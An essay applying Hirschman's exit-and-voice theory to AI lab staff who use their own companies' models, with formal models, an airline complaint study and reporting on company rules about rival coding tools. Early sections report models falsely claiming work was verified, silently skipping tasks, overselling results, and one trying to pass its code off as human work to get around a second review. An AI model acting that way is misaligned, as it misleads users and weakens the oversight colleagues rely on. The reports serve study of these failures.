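# Exit and voice when AI lab employees use their own company's models

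## What do exit, voice and loyalty mean for users of an AI model?

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms exit, voice and loyalty in a 1970 book of that name, as part of a theory about how firms, schools and governments recover after they decline in quality. Unhappy people can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and their attachment to the organization (loyalty) affects which they do. AI companies are an unusual case because their employees use the models they build for their own daily work. An employee who finds a fault in the company's model can press for a repair in different ways from a paying customer, and those ways may work better or worse.

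In 2026 an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked a nearly finished version of its next model to rebuild a workflow that produces revenue reports. The model edited the workflow and ran several checks that inspect code without running it. It was also supposed to run the workflow but didn't, yet its reply described the change as "verified end-to-end". The employee ran the workflow straight away and got an error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes the exchange. Anthropic put 16 of 886 everyday uses by staff in the same category, in which the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't.

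Paying users run into this too. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that when he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning the omission. The research group Transluce tried to count such cases. Its *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used an AI model to check thousands of real coding sessions for "overselling", meaning any message that would leave a reasonable user thinking the work was better, more complete or better verified than the evidence supported. The model flagged 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, and rated 1.8% of the sessions severe. It flagged 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions. That gap may have little to do with the models, because people bring different tasks and habits to a coding session.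 Anthropic's lower count doesn't show that staff get a more honest model either, because Anthropic looked only for clear-cut mistakes, such as those a competent employee would not make.

Suppose an engineer at the lab and a subscriber outside it hit this fault in the same week. The subscriber can cancel and sign up for a rival's coding assistant that evening, or can press the thumbs-down button, write to customer support or complain in public. The engineer has no subscription to cancel, and leaving fully would mean resigning, which would be out of proportion to a broken revenue report. But the engineer can send the whole transcript to the people who trained the model, who are colleagues and may well answer.

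### Hirschman's two alarms

Hirschman started by assuming that every organization lapses from time to time. Even a well-run firm lets its quality slip, often for accidental reasons that it could easily fix, but its managers may be slow to notice and need something to alert them.

Exit is the alarm that economists know best. It means leaving a product or organization because one is dissatisfied with it. Customers go elsewhere, revenue falls, and managers start looking for the cause. For this to work, some customers must leave and enough must stay to pay for the repair, because a firm that loses everybody at once learns its lesson too late. Voice is any attempt to change an unsatisfactory state of affairs instead of escaping it. Hirschman made the definition wide on purpose: a bug report counts, and so does a protest outside the office. Loyalty is attachment that makes a person stay longer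 than the quality of the product or organization alone would justify. He saw a use in it, since the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and loyalty keeps some of them around to complain. (It may also make them slower to see a fault, or to mention it.)

Exit is impersonal and either-or, since a customer simply buys or doesn't, without having to face anyone or explain why. Voice can range from a grumble to a campaign, and it includes reasons. When a user cancels, the AI company sees only that it has lost a subscriber, and the cause could be the price, an outage, a rival's launch or a false claim about a test. A user who complains can say that the model described a workflow as tested when nobody had run it, and can attach the transcript. Providing that extra information takes work from the person who complains. In a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*,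 Hirschman explained that he had assumed exit was generally costless except where loyalty is present, whereas voice takes time, effort and perhaps money.

Exit is a little less of an either-or choice with AI subscriptions. Many users can keep two subscriptions and move work between them, so a company can lose some of a customer's use long before the customer cancels. A cancellation form that asks for a reason also lets departing users exercise some voice.

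That last case relates to an objection the political philosopher Brian Barry made to the theory in 1974. He pointed out that people make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, and that Hirschman had run them together. A subscriber can leave with or without an angry public post, and an employee who stays can argue or say nothing. Employees who stay and say nothing are the difficult case for an AI company, because their managers can't easily tell whether they are satisfied.

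### Leaving the model and leaving the company

"Exit" has one meaning for a subscriber but two for an employee of the company that makes the model. *Product exit* means using the model less or not at all, whether or not one stays at the company. *Job exit* means resigning. An engineer who gives up on the model and goes back to writing code by hand has made a product exit but kept the job. A researcher who resigns over the company's choice of customers has made a job exit, and may still think the model is excellent. A resignation is therefore poor evidence about how a model behaves, unless the person resigning gives the model's behavior as the reason. It also removes someone who could have kept reporting faults from inside the company.

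Voice is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean reporting a bug or dissenting from company policy. An ordinary bug report concerns something that nobody at the company wanted, such as the false claim about the revenue workflow. Dissent concerns something the company chose, such as whom it sells to or how soon it releases a model, so it challenges the company's authority in a way that a bug report does not. A company can respond quickly to bug reports and still ignore dissent.

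A complaint about a model's behavior can be both a bug report and an objection to a decision. Before it released the 2026 models, Anthropic had an earlier Claude model compare a draft of its safety findings with the company's internal discussions, and it published the result. According to the review, staff had expected some of the ways the new model was worse, as likely consequences of decisions that improved it elsewhere. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable. An employee who reports one of those faults may think of it as a bug, while the manager who accepted the trade-off sees the report as an argument about that decision.

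### Where a model's behavior comes from

*Model behavior* means how a model acts and answers, including its honesty, tone, diligence and respect for instructions, as opposed to what it can do. The workflow that crashed was a failure of ability, while the claim to have tested it was a failure of behavior. The line can be hard to draw, as Greenblatt admits about many of his own examples. But he also found that when he asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not, so an accurate report was available. Whether the model meant to mislead is less important. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* leaves intent out of its definition of overselling and tests whether the user would be left with a false picture when an accurate one was available.

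Most of a model's behavior comes from training. A company first trains the model on a huge body of text, then trains it further toward the kind of answers the company wants. The company can also begin each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Product settings determine which tools the model can use, how much text it can take in, and which filters intercept risky requests.

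A fault or its repair can be in any of these places. In tests of the 2026 models, Anthropic found some worse responses to people talking about suicide and self-harm. The company addressed most of the problem by changing the system prompt in its claude.ai app, and left the repair in training to future releases. Such a change helps people who use the app, but may not help developers or staff who reach the same model another way. Staff and customers may also be using slightly different systems. Fable 5, the version for general use, is the same trained model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and Anthropic ran most of its behavior tests on Mythos 5, outside the customer apps.

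Companies have two main ways to check whether a repair worked. An *evaluation* is a repeatable test that scores a model on a set of tasks or behaviors. These tasks can come from staff work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its GPT-6 Astra model (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as the earlier model Sol. An *A/B test* gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares what they do. Evaluations miss whatever nobody thought to measure, and A/B tests measure what users respond to, which is different from what is good for them. If few users check the work, a version whose replies sound finished could beat one whose replies point out gaps.

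### The claim that markets discipline models

On an optimistic view, customers leave models that behave badly, so a company that sells models has a reason to make them behave well. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the general market argument to AI, saying that companies usually give customers what they want and that those that don't generally lose out to those that do. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a stronger argument in *Want to win the AGI race?* in 2023. He suggested that alignment, roughly the work of getting a model to do what people intend, could become the main limit on selling advanced models. He doubted that a company could put a future model to work across the economy if it couldn't keep the model from breaking the law.

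For exit to fix a fault in a model, a customer must notice the fault, blame the model for it and have somewhere better to go. The company must then see the loss and work out which behavior caused it. Greenblatt accepts that commercial pressure helps, and expects it to fix the faults that are easy to notice and measure. He gave about a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where even experts often disagree.

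This mechanism doesn't cover use by the company's own staff. An employee who gives up on the model doesn't cancel a subscription or give a rival a sale. Much of this use also happens before a model is on the market. Anthropic's staff, for example, worked extensively with Mythos 5 before its release. The company still has a motive to listen, because staff time is expensive, and Greenblatt notes that the same faults get in the way of using models for AI research. But wasted staff hours don't show up in churn, the share of paying customers who cancel or move elsewhere in a given period, so employees have to report the problems or someone has to look for them.

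Anthropic collects comments from staff and from outside users who try a model early. In 2026, both groups reported that the model abandoned complex tasks before finishing, made up user approvals, and wrote dense, hard-to-follow prose. Some of these comments did not match the company's own measurements, but Anthropic concluded that nothing in them meaningfully contradicted its tests. The company can therefore consider a complaint and still give more weight to its measurements. Anthropic found the revenue workflow by having Claude search records of staff sessions for mistakes. This is neither exit nor voice, since the employee need not have complained to anyone.

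### Three kinds of fault

How well exit and voice work depends on the fault. Some faults hurt the user in ways the user notices. The revenue workflow, for example, crashed as soon as the employee ran it. A customer in that position has good reason to cancel, an employee has good reason to complain, and both know what went wrong.

Other faults please the user. A model that praises weak work or goes along with a bad idea may leave people more satisfied than an honest one would. Greenblatt describes an extreme case, in which someone comes out of long sessions with a model convinced that they have achieved something important, when the work is really crankery. That person sees no reason to complain or leave. If anything, they may leave if the company corrects the fault.

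Some faults stay hidden or harm someone other than the user. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings found cases in which it stopped a task early for reasons connected with fatigue or a limited budget of text, but didn't mention this in its reply, so the user could not have known. The company also caught the model trying to record its own code as a human's work, which would have cut the number of approvals the change needed from two to one. The employee had asked for quick merges and would have got one, while the harm would have fallen on colleagues who rely on the second review. A permission check stopped the attempt, but it is hard to see why the employee would have objected if it had succeeded.

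The same behavior can belong in different groups depending on who checks, and when. The false claim about the revenue workflow became a noticed fault because one employee ran the workflow immediately. While monitoring a software release for another Anthropic employee, the model reported no sign of errors, having looked for only one type. An hour later it was still reporting that things looked healthy, while tens of thousands of errors piled up under other names. The fault was hidden for that hour, so the employee knew of nothing to complain about. Transluce, working from outside the company, also found omissions much harder to catch than active misbehavior, because the judge had to check the entire session for something that wasn't there. For similar reasons, it decided not to measure laziness at all.

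## Do complaints gain or lose force when users cannot leave?

An engineer at an AI lab who notices a false claim in the output of the company's model can complain, but often can't use a rival's model for the work instead. Such an engineer is a captive user, someone whom rules, contracts or cost keep from switching to another supplier. Hirschman thought that captive users may complain more, because they have no other remedy, but that managers may also ignore them, because they can't leave. Economists and political scientists later used mathematical models of his theory to try to work out when each effect outweighs the other.

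### The case for locking people in

Hirschman came to the subject through the Nigerian railways, which he observed in the 1960s while studying development projects. The railways ran badly, and trucks were taking freight from them even where trains should have had the advantage, as in carrying peanuts some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. The railways did not improve, although an economist would expect such competition to force them to.

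Part of Hirschman's explanation was that railway managers could count on the national treasury to cover their losses, so they worried little about customers who left for the trucks. The shippers who minded the bad service most were also the first to leave, and they would have made the most trouble had they stayed. Hirschman thought that without the trucks, angry shippers who depended on the trains might have forced a reform.

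Hirschman preferred lock-in to competition only under two conditions. Exit must be failing to correct the organization while still removing its most alert and demanding customers, and voice must be capable of working once those customers have to stay. The second condition matters because preventing customers from leaving does not in itself make managers listen. The formal model in Franzini (2016), in *Efficient Institutions*, narrows the argument further. People do sometimes leave when complaining would have been more efficient, but in fewer circumstances than Hirschman seemed to imply. Organizations also decline for different reasons, and some need both exit and voice to recover.

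The staff of an AI company fit the first condition fairly well, since when an engineer gives up on the model, the company loses no revenue but does lose one of its most knowledgeable critics. Whether the second condition holds depends on what the company does with complaints.

In a related argument about elections, Hirschman held that voters with "nowhere else to go" have more influence over their party than Harold Hotelling's 1929 economic model implies. Hotelling placed customers along a line and asked where two competing shops would open. Both end up near the middle, because each can count on the customers behind it and has to compete only for those in between. Applied to politics, the model implies that two parties will both court the center and neglect voters at the far ends. Hirschman argued that these captive voters have the strongest reason to use every other kind of influence, and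 that committed party members can fill meetings, write letters and refuse to campaign. His example was the Republican Party's choice of Barry Goldwater as its presidential candidate in 1964, which is hard to explain if the party was only chasing the center. Employees of an AI company resemble those party members in being few compared with the customers but much closer to the people who make the decisions.

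### A threat needs somewhere to go

The theory also suggests that complaints carry less force when users cannot leave. A subscriber can threaten to switch the whole team to another product next month unless the false test reports stop, while an engineer inside the company can only demand that they stop.

Hirschman thought that a good alternative makes people less willing to go to the trouble of complaining, but he accepted that managers take a complaint more seriously when they know the person making it could leave. He therefore argued that exit should be possible, but not too easy or too attractive as soon as quality slips. He again used political parties as an example. Members of the only party in a dictatorship have nowhere else to go, so its leaders can ignore them. Where there are many similar parties, an unhappy member switches to another instead of arguing. Hirschman favored a system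 with very few parties, far enough apart that members would think hard before switching, but not so far that they never would.

By that standard, a software team that has built its work around one AI model, and would need a few weeks to move, is in a good position to complain. A subscriber with two rival assistants open can switch so easily that there is little reason to complain. An employee who may use only the company's own model is near the other extreme. The employee could still write code by hand or resign, but managers know that either would be a considerable sacrifice.

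### How much pressure does each one create?

In Appendix A of the book, Hirschman drew a diagram of the pressure that a fall in quality puts on a firm. Exit pressure grows with the number of customers who leave, since the firm loses the price of a purchase with each one. Potential voice grows with the number who stay multiplied by how far quality has dropped. A small fault that annoys many people can therefore produce as much discontent as a serious fault that annoys a few.

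Suppose 1,000 customers pay $20 a month for an AI model, its quality falls by ten points on some agreed scale, and 100 of them leave. The company loses $2,000 a month. The 900 who stay are each ten points worse off, which makes 9,000 units of potential voice. These figures are not comparable, because one measures money and the other annoyance, and Hirschman said the two could not simply be added. Their effect depends on how strongly managers react to each.

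If nobody can leave, the lost revenue falls from $2,000 to nothing, while potential voice rises from 9,000 to 10,000, or about 11%. On these figures, lock-in removes all the pressure from exit and adds only a little potential voice. It could still be worthwhile if managers were ignoring the lost revenue anyway, as in Nigeria, or if the customers who would have left are unusually vocal. If each of those 100 customers counts for twenty ordinary complainers, keeping them raises potential voice from 9,000 to 29,000. Much of Hirschman's argument for lock-in therefore depends on who leaves first.

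### When is a complaint worth the trouble?

Appendix B turns to a single customer, who must choose between a sure alternative and the chance that a complaint will work. A simplified version of the choice is to complain if

p × B − c > the best alternative.

Here p is the chance that the complaint gets the fault repaired, B is what the repair is worth to the person complaining, and c is the burden of complaining, mostly time and effort. The best alternative is the better of switching and putting up with the fault, and putting up with it counts as 0. The table shows three invented users, each with B = 100 and c = 5.

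| User | Chance of a repair (p) | Value of complaining | Best alternative | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free customer with a good rival to go to | 0.02 | −3 | 70 | Leaves |
| Captive user | 0.02 | −3 | 0 | Stays silent |
| User who gains little by switching but can credibly threaten it | 0.10 | 5 | 2 | Complains |

The free customer would complain rather than leave only if the chance of a repair were above 75%. Captivity lowers that threshold to a little over 5%, but the captive user has only a 2% chance and so says nothing. The third user needs a chance above 7% and complains, because the threat to leave raises the chance of a repair to 10%.

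A user who cannot leave would also complain if the complaint had a 6% chance of working, so the result depends on the numbers. Even without a threat to leave, an employee may well have better odds than an outside customer, because the complaint goes to colleagues.

The rule treats complaining and leaving as alternatives, but a customer can complain first and leave if nothing happens. For the free customer in the table, that plan is worth 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 70 − 5, or 65.6, which is still less than the 70 from leaving at once. But the chance of success that makes complaining worthwhile falls from 75% to about 17%, because a customer whose complaint fails now loses only the effort (and some waiting time, which the calculation ignores). Free customers should therefore complain more often than the simple rule implies. The rule also assumes that people know their chances, that a repair either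 works completely or doesn't happen, and that nobody enjoys complaining. For an employee, c may include the awkwardness of criticizing a colleague's work.

Another problem is that B counts only the benefit to the person who complains. Suppose that 1,000 employees would each gain 100 from the same repair. A complaint with a 2% chance of success costs 5 and is worth 2,000 to them together. But it is worth only 2 to the person who writes it, so nobody does, and each may hope that somebody else will. Economists call this free-riding. It is less of a problem with refunds, which go only to the customer who asked, than with repairs to a model's behavior, which usually reach everybody who uses that model.

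Loyalty could lead a captive employee to complain. If the employee gives each colleague's gain just one hundredth of the weight of their own, the complaint has a net value of about 17, and the employee writes it. People who believe in their company's mission might weigh colleagues' gains this way without much thought, and may also count the benefit to customers.

### When users organize

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) treats voice as something people do together. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach wrote about citizens and the leaders of a state, but intended the model for any organization whose members can leave. The members and leaders divide something worth 1. If the members leave, they get q and the leaders get r. These add up to less than 1, so there is always some deal that both sides would prefer to exit. Before any bargaining, the members decide whether to organize,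 which lowers their payoff by w.

If the members don't organize, the leaders offer them q, the least that will keep them. If they do, the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, and the members get (1 + q − r) ÷ 2. The members are therefore better off organizing when w is less than (1 − q − r) ÷ 2.

In an invented example, the leaders' exit payoff and the cost of organizing are both 0.2. Captive members, who would get nothing by leaving, can expect 0.4 if they organize and 0 if they don't, so they organize and are left with 0.2 after subtracting the cost. Members who could get 0.6 elsewhere would raise their share only to 0.7 by organizing. That gain is smaller than the cost, so they stay quiet and receive 0.6. Only the captive members complain, yet they end up with a third as much. A manager or researcher who judged influence by the number of complaints would wrongly conclude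 that the captive members had more of it.

Scholars disagreed over whether exit helps or hurts voice because a better alternative makes people less likely to organize but strengthens their position once they do.

Gehlbach adds that voice also depends on how much the leaders would suffer if people left, a relationship Hirschman did not emphasize. If the leaders' exit payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.7, captive members could win only 0.15 by organizing, which is too little to justify the effort, so they give up. Gehlbach suggests that something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when workers often quietly accepted long pay delays. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated the local labor market and had little to fear from workers leaving. An AI company would be in a similar position if it would hardly suffer when its staff stopped using its model, but not if it depended on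 the model for its own research.

Loyalty takes two forms in this game. It can make leaving more painful, and then members do worse because the leaders can offer them less. It can also make speaking up easier, which can leave members better off. An employee who refuses on principle to use a rival's model has the first kind of loyalty, and one who feels obliged to report every fault has the second, though the same person may have both.

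Gehlbach also concludes that leaders always gain by making voice harder. Making exit harder both helps and hurts them, because they can offer members less but members become more likely to organize. These conclusions follow from the assumption that leaders and members want different things. Gehlbach's leaders act knowingly, unlike Hirschman's managers, who may not have noticed a problem. Gehlbach's game therefore fits dissent over a company's decisions better than it fits a bug report, which a company has little reason to silence.

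The game departs from Hirschman in two other ways. Nobody in it leaves, because the leaders know what each side wants and always offer just enough to keep the members. The members are also identical, so the louder or fussier ones can't leave first, as they did in the Nigerian story. Gehlbach lists differences among members as one of the things the game leaves out, along with free-riding and private information. That omission is serious for a company such as Google, where some employees can use a rival's model and others can't.

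The same gap appeared when Gehlbach applied the game to East Germany. For decades the chance of getting to West Germany had helped keep protest down, yet in 1989 emigration and demonstrations grew together. The game can account for this if protest became less dangerous faster than leaving became easier. But it doesn't explain the government's earlier practice of encouraging some of its loudest opponents to emigrate, which worked because those people were different from everyone else.

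### What airline passengers did

Evidence on this question is scarce, partly because companies rarely show outsiders the complaints they receive. According to *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017), a Digitopoly blog post about research on American airlines, market share and churn give a rough measure of exit, but voice is harder to observe. The researchers therefore used complaints that passengers had posted publicly on Twitter.

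*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) begins with a formal model of why customers complain to a company. A customer buys repeatedly from the same firm. When something goes wrong, the customer can complain, which takes effort. The firm can then offer a concession, such as a payment or better service in future, but no contract obliges it to. If the firm does nothing, the customer's only sanction is to leave for good, so the firm will make the concession only if keeping the customer is worth more to it than the concession.

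With some relabeling, the condition for this arrangement to hold is

d × m ÷ (1 − d × (1 − s)) ≥ c,

where m is the firm's profit margin on the customer in each period, s is the chance that something goes wrong, c is the cost of complaining and d is how much both sides value next period compared with this one. Take d as 0.9, s as 0.1 and c as 5. The left side is then about 4.7 times the margin, so the margin must be at least 1.06 or so. Below that, the customer isn't worth what it would take to make complaining worthwhile, and an unhappy customer has no reason to expect an answer.

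Competition lowers margins, which gives firms less reason to listen to customers, so complaints should be more common where a few firms dominate. Under perfect competition, the margin and the reason to listen both disappear. Complaints may also fail under a pure monopoly, because a customer's threat to leave isn't believable when they will have to come "crawling back", as Gans and colleagues put it. Hirschman had also argued for a position between the two extremes, but mainly by considering what customers would do. Gans and colleagues' argument relies heavily on the firm's interest in keeping a profitable customer.

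To test this, the researchers bought every tweet that mentioned one of the seven largest US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. They removed retweets, the airlines' own posts, and tweets about things like sports arenas and Manchester United. They also dropped a few unusual days, including three in April 2014 affected by a fake bomb threat and by a pornographic image that an airline's customer service account posted. About 3.86 million tweets remained, and the researchers linked 1.39 million of them to a city, mostly through the location in the user's profile.

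For each airline, city and day, they compared the number of tweets with the number of flights that left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled. They compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so a snowstorm that delayed everybody would not distort the result. Then they checked whether passengers reacted more strongly when the airline ran a large share of the city's flights.

Passengers complained more when service got worse, though the average effect was small. When delays and cancellations rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), tweets rose by 0.078 of a standard deviation. The effect was much larger for airlines that ran a large share of a city's flights. Compared with airlines that ran less than 15% of flights, the increase in tweets was about 85% larger for those that ran 30% to 50%, and more than twice as large for those that ran over half.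 Airlines that ran 15% to 30% differed little from those under 15%. The published version of the study, *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021), reports the same pattern.

Tweets that mentioned delays or related problems rose about twice as much as other tweets, and the influence of market share was larger for delays that were the airline's own fault. This suggests that passengers weren't tweeting more just because they were stuck at an airport with nothing to do. The market share result also agrees with research on telephone companies by Beard, Macher and Mayo, who found fewer complaints to the US regulator in more competitive markets.

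So people complained more where it was harder to leave. They may have had no other remedy, or they may have expected a dominant airline to care about keeping them. We can't tell which from the number of tweets alone, but the airlines' replies are some evidence for the second explanation. Airlines answered 21.4% of all tweets, and 34.7% of those that mentioned the airline's account name. They were more likely to answer people from cities where they ran over 30% of the flights, and people who mentioned a frequent-flier program. Both groups are probably more profitable. Passengers who got an answer were also more likely to tweet at the airline again.

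A public reply from an airline doesn't mean that its flights have become more punctual. Miller (2016), in *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty*, a set of slides discussing the research, objected that it explains what causes voice but doesn't show whether voice disciplines firms or can replace exit. This is the study's main limitation here. It supports the claim that people with fewer alternatives speak up more, but provides much less evidence about whether they get what they want. Gehlbach's captive members also spoke up more, but they got less.

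The passengers were not truly captive, either. Even in a city where one airline ran over half the flights, they could often choose another or stay home. The dominant airline also earned high fares from them, whereas an AI company's employees don't pay to use its models. If a company listens only to keep profitable customers, its own staff have little to bargain with beyond the value of their time and the company's fear of losing them.

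But a company may also listen because it wants the information. Gans and colleagues cite Fornell and Wernerfelt, who argued that firms will want to encourage complaints when they cannot easily observe failures themselves. They also cite research that found evidence of vehicle defects in social media posts. Many faults in an AI model, such as false claims about testing, are similarly hard for the company to observe. A captive employee's report of such a fault could therefore influence the company without a threat to leave, if the company wants to fix the fault. If the company has already accepted the fault as a tradeoff, it learns little from the report, and the employee again has no leverage.

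### Whose complaints change the product?

Unlike the faults discussed so far, which everybody dislikes, many product changes please some users and annoy others. Hirschman predicted that firms would respond to these changes with a bias, because annoyed customers leave if they can and complain if they are captive. A firm whose managers react more strongly to complaints than to lost sales will quickly reverse the changes that captive users dislike and keep the others for longer, so the product drifts toward what captive users want. If managers react mainly to lost sales, it drifts toward what users who can leave want.

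At an AI company, many of the captive users are the people who build the model. Suppose one update makes the model's answers longer, with more explanation, and another makes them short and technical. The engineers complain about the first update, and somebody reverses it within days. The second suits the engineers but annoys beginners, some of whom cancel without giving a reason, and months may pass before anyone connects the cancellations to the style of the answers. If this happens often enough, the model ends up suited to engineers, while the company's staff sincerely report that it keeps getting better.

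The airline study does not test this prediction, because it counted what passengers wrote but did not track what the airlines changed. The drift would not always harm customers. Engineers and subscribers both want the model to stop reporting that it has tested work when it hasn't, and a company that gives extra weight to staff complaints may fix that fault sooner. But when the two groups want different things, a large number of staff complaints is a poor guide to what everyone else wants.

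## Can lab employees switch to a rival's model, and what happens when some can?

Most staff at AI companies have some freedom to use a rival's model, and how much they have can change within months. Economic models of exit and voice usually cover only users who are either captive or free. Between late 2025 and late 2026, Amazon discouraged its engineers from using rival coding tools and then supplied those tools, while Microsoft did roughly the reverse. Google let some of its AI researchers use a competitor's model but required most other staff to use its own. Nearly all of these disputes concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with a Claude model, or Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

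### What keeps staff from switching

Four barriers can keep an employee from using a rival's model: the employer's rules, the rival's terms, confidentiality, and the fear that the rival's output will end up in training data. Employees can get some of these removed much more easily than others by complaining to their own managers.

Employers' rules are the most obvious barrier. In November 2025 Amazon told staff that it did not plan to support additional coding tools from other companies, and in April 2026 Google was barring most of its employees from using Claude Code and Codex. Google's reason was security, since a coding tool reads the code it works on and sends some of it to whoever runs the model. But the people who write these rules work for the same company as the employees who are frustrated by them, and they can make exceptions.

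An AI lab does not control the terms on which its employees can use a rival's model. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from building competing products with Claude or training other companies' models on it, according to Storyboard18, an Indian business news site. In 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. In January 2026 engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found they could no longer use Claude through Cursor, a widely used coding platform. Tony Wu, an xAI cofounder, told staff in an email that Anthropic appeared to be enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. Engineers could complain to Wu, but he could not restore their access.

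Wu expected productivity to suffer, but added that "it really forces us to develop our own coding products and models". This is how a manager might put Hirschman's case for locking people in. Wu made this prediction in the week of the cut-off and had good reason to cheer up the staff, so it is not evidence that xAI's own tools got better.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have treated all its competitors alike. A few months later, some of the teams that build Gemini, Google's main model, were using Claude Code. Google may have had a separate agreement, as large customers often do.

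Confidentiality concerns can rule out one of a developer's models while leaving others available. In June 2026 Microsoft stopped its staff from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required that prompts to that model be stored for 30 days, or up to two years if its systems flagged them, according to Hale's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (2026). Kanchwala's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that the block covered the model in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but not other Claude models with no data retention. Okemwa's *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (2026) describes the ban as temporary. The worry would be greater at a company that trains its own leading models, because its engineers' prompts could reveal unreleased work to a direct competitor.

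Meta also worried that output from rivals' tools could get into the data it uses to train its own models. In June 2026 The Information described internal guidelines that strictly limited how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division could use Claude Code and Codex. One memo told teams to pause some tasks for this reason. Training a model on another model's output, known as distillation, can be a cheap way to copy a competitor's work, and the memo warned of "serious escalations with partner companies". Meta was trying to build replacements for those tools, so the limits affected some of the people with the most to learn from using them.

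Elsewhere at Meta, staff had much more freedom. Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* that roughly 60,000 employees used Claude Code earlier in 2026. By October that number had fallen to about 30,000, mainly because Meta steered people toward Muse Code, its competing product, and MetaCode, an internal-only tool. Meta brought about much of this decline, though the totals alone would make it look like product exit from Claude.

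None of the reporting on these cases covers what Anthropic and OpenAI tell their own staff about using rival models. Whatever OpenAI's rules were, the 2025 cut-off would have limited its engineers' use of Claude. Anthropic's engineers may have little desire to switch, since engineers at other companies kept asking for Anthropic's tool. Outsiders can't easily tell whether employees who keep using their own company's model don't want to switch or aren't able to.

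### Google's haves and have-nots

In April 2026, Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* described a split between staff who could use Claude and those who could not. Some employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had received access for coding in the preceding months, according to three people familiar with the matter. Most other Google employees could use only the company's internal Gemini tools. The difference caused tension because Google was pressing everybody to use AI more.

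In a Bloomberg report that month, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*, a former employee said that staff could ask for an exception to the ban if they could show a business case. Three former employees said that the DeepMind teams using Claude Code included some working on Gemini, internal applications and open source models. "You want the best people to use the best tool, even inside Google," one former employee said.

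So some of Gemini's developers were among the people with the best alternative to it. Like the Nigerian railways, Google could lose its best critics if these developers did their own coding with Claude and stopped running into Gemini's faults. But unlike the peanut shippers, they were still responsible for the product they had stopped using, and they could compare it directly with Claude.

The have-nots, by contrast, ran into Gemini's faults at work, but most of them had no part in training it. Google had also spread Gemini's coding abilities across half a dozen products with different names, and engineers who tried the internal tools often found that there wasn't enough computing power. An engineer who gave up on the tools for either reason would have told Google very little about the model.

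On April 13 the programmer Steve Yegge, a former Google employee, set off a public argument over how far Google had fallen behind. After talking with a friend who had been a technical director there for about 20 years, he posted that Google's engineers had adopted AI about as much as those at John Deere, the tractor maker. By his account, about 20% heavily used agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps), another 20% refused to use AI, and the rest used simpler chat tools. Willison (2026) collected the replies. Addy Osmani, answering on Google's behalf, wrote that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait".

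Osmani's figure does not settle the matter, because it counts anyone who used such tools in a given week, and many of them may have used them only lightly. Yegge's evidence was also weak. It began with one conversation. A week later he added that Googlers from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously and broadly confirmed it, but people who respond to a viral complaint are not a fair sample of a company's engineers.

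### What became of the coding push

By late April Google had begun setting up what The Information called a "strike team" to build better coding models, according to a summary of the report in Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026). The team's leader was Sebastian Borgeaud, a DeepMind research engineer who had led the first and largest stage of training there. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, and Sergey Brin, a cofounder of Google, also took part. Brin wrote in a leaked memo that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution".

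According to The Information, the push began because DeepMind engineers believed that Anthropic's latest coding models were better than Gemini. This is the best evidence in the Google case that staff opinion affected the company's priorities, and it concerns the employees who had access to Anthropic's models. Business Today, drawing on Bloomberg, adds that Google planned to combine its scattered coding tools into one system built around Antigravity, its platform for coding with agents. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, was also working on coding.

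Some of the new models were for internal use only. Google meant to train them on its private code, which would probably make them more useful to its engineers, but it reportedly could not release such models to the public. If a company answers staff complaints with a model that only its staff can use, the complaints may stop while the fault remains in the model customers pay for. Employees would also be less likely to notice what was wrong with that model, because they would be using a different one every day.

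Results were slow to appear. Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall in April that DeepMind had to move faster. Cai (2026) reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that by August Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months after internal tests showed that it still lagged behind rivals. Jumper had left for Anthropic in June. In August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman, and Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the lab.

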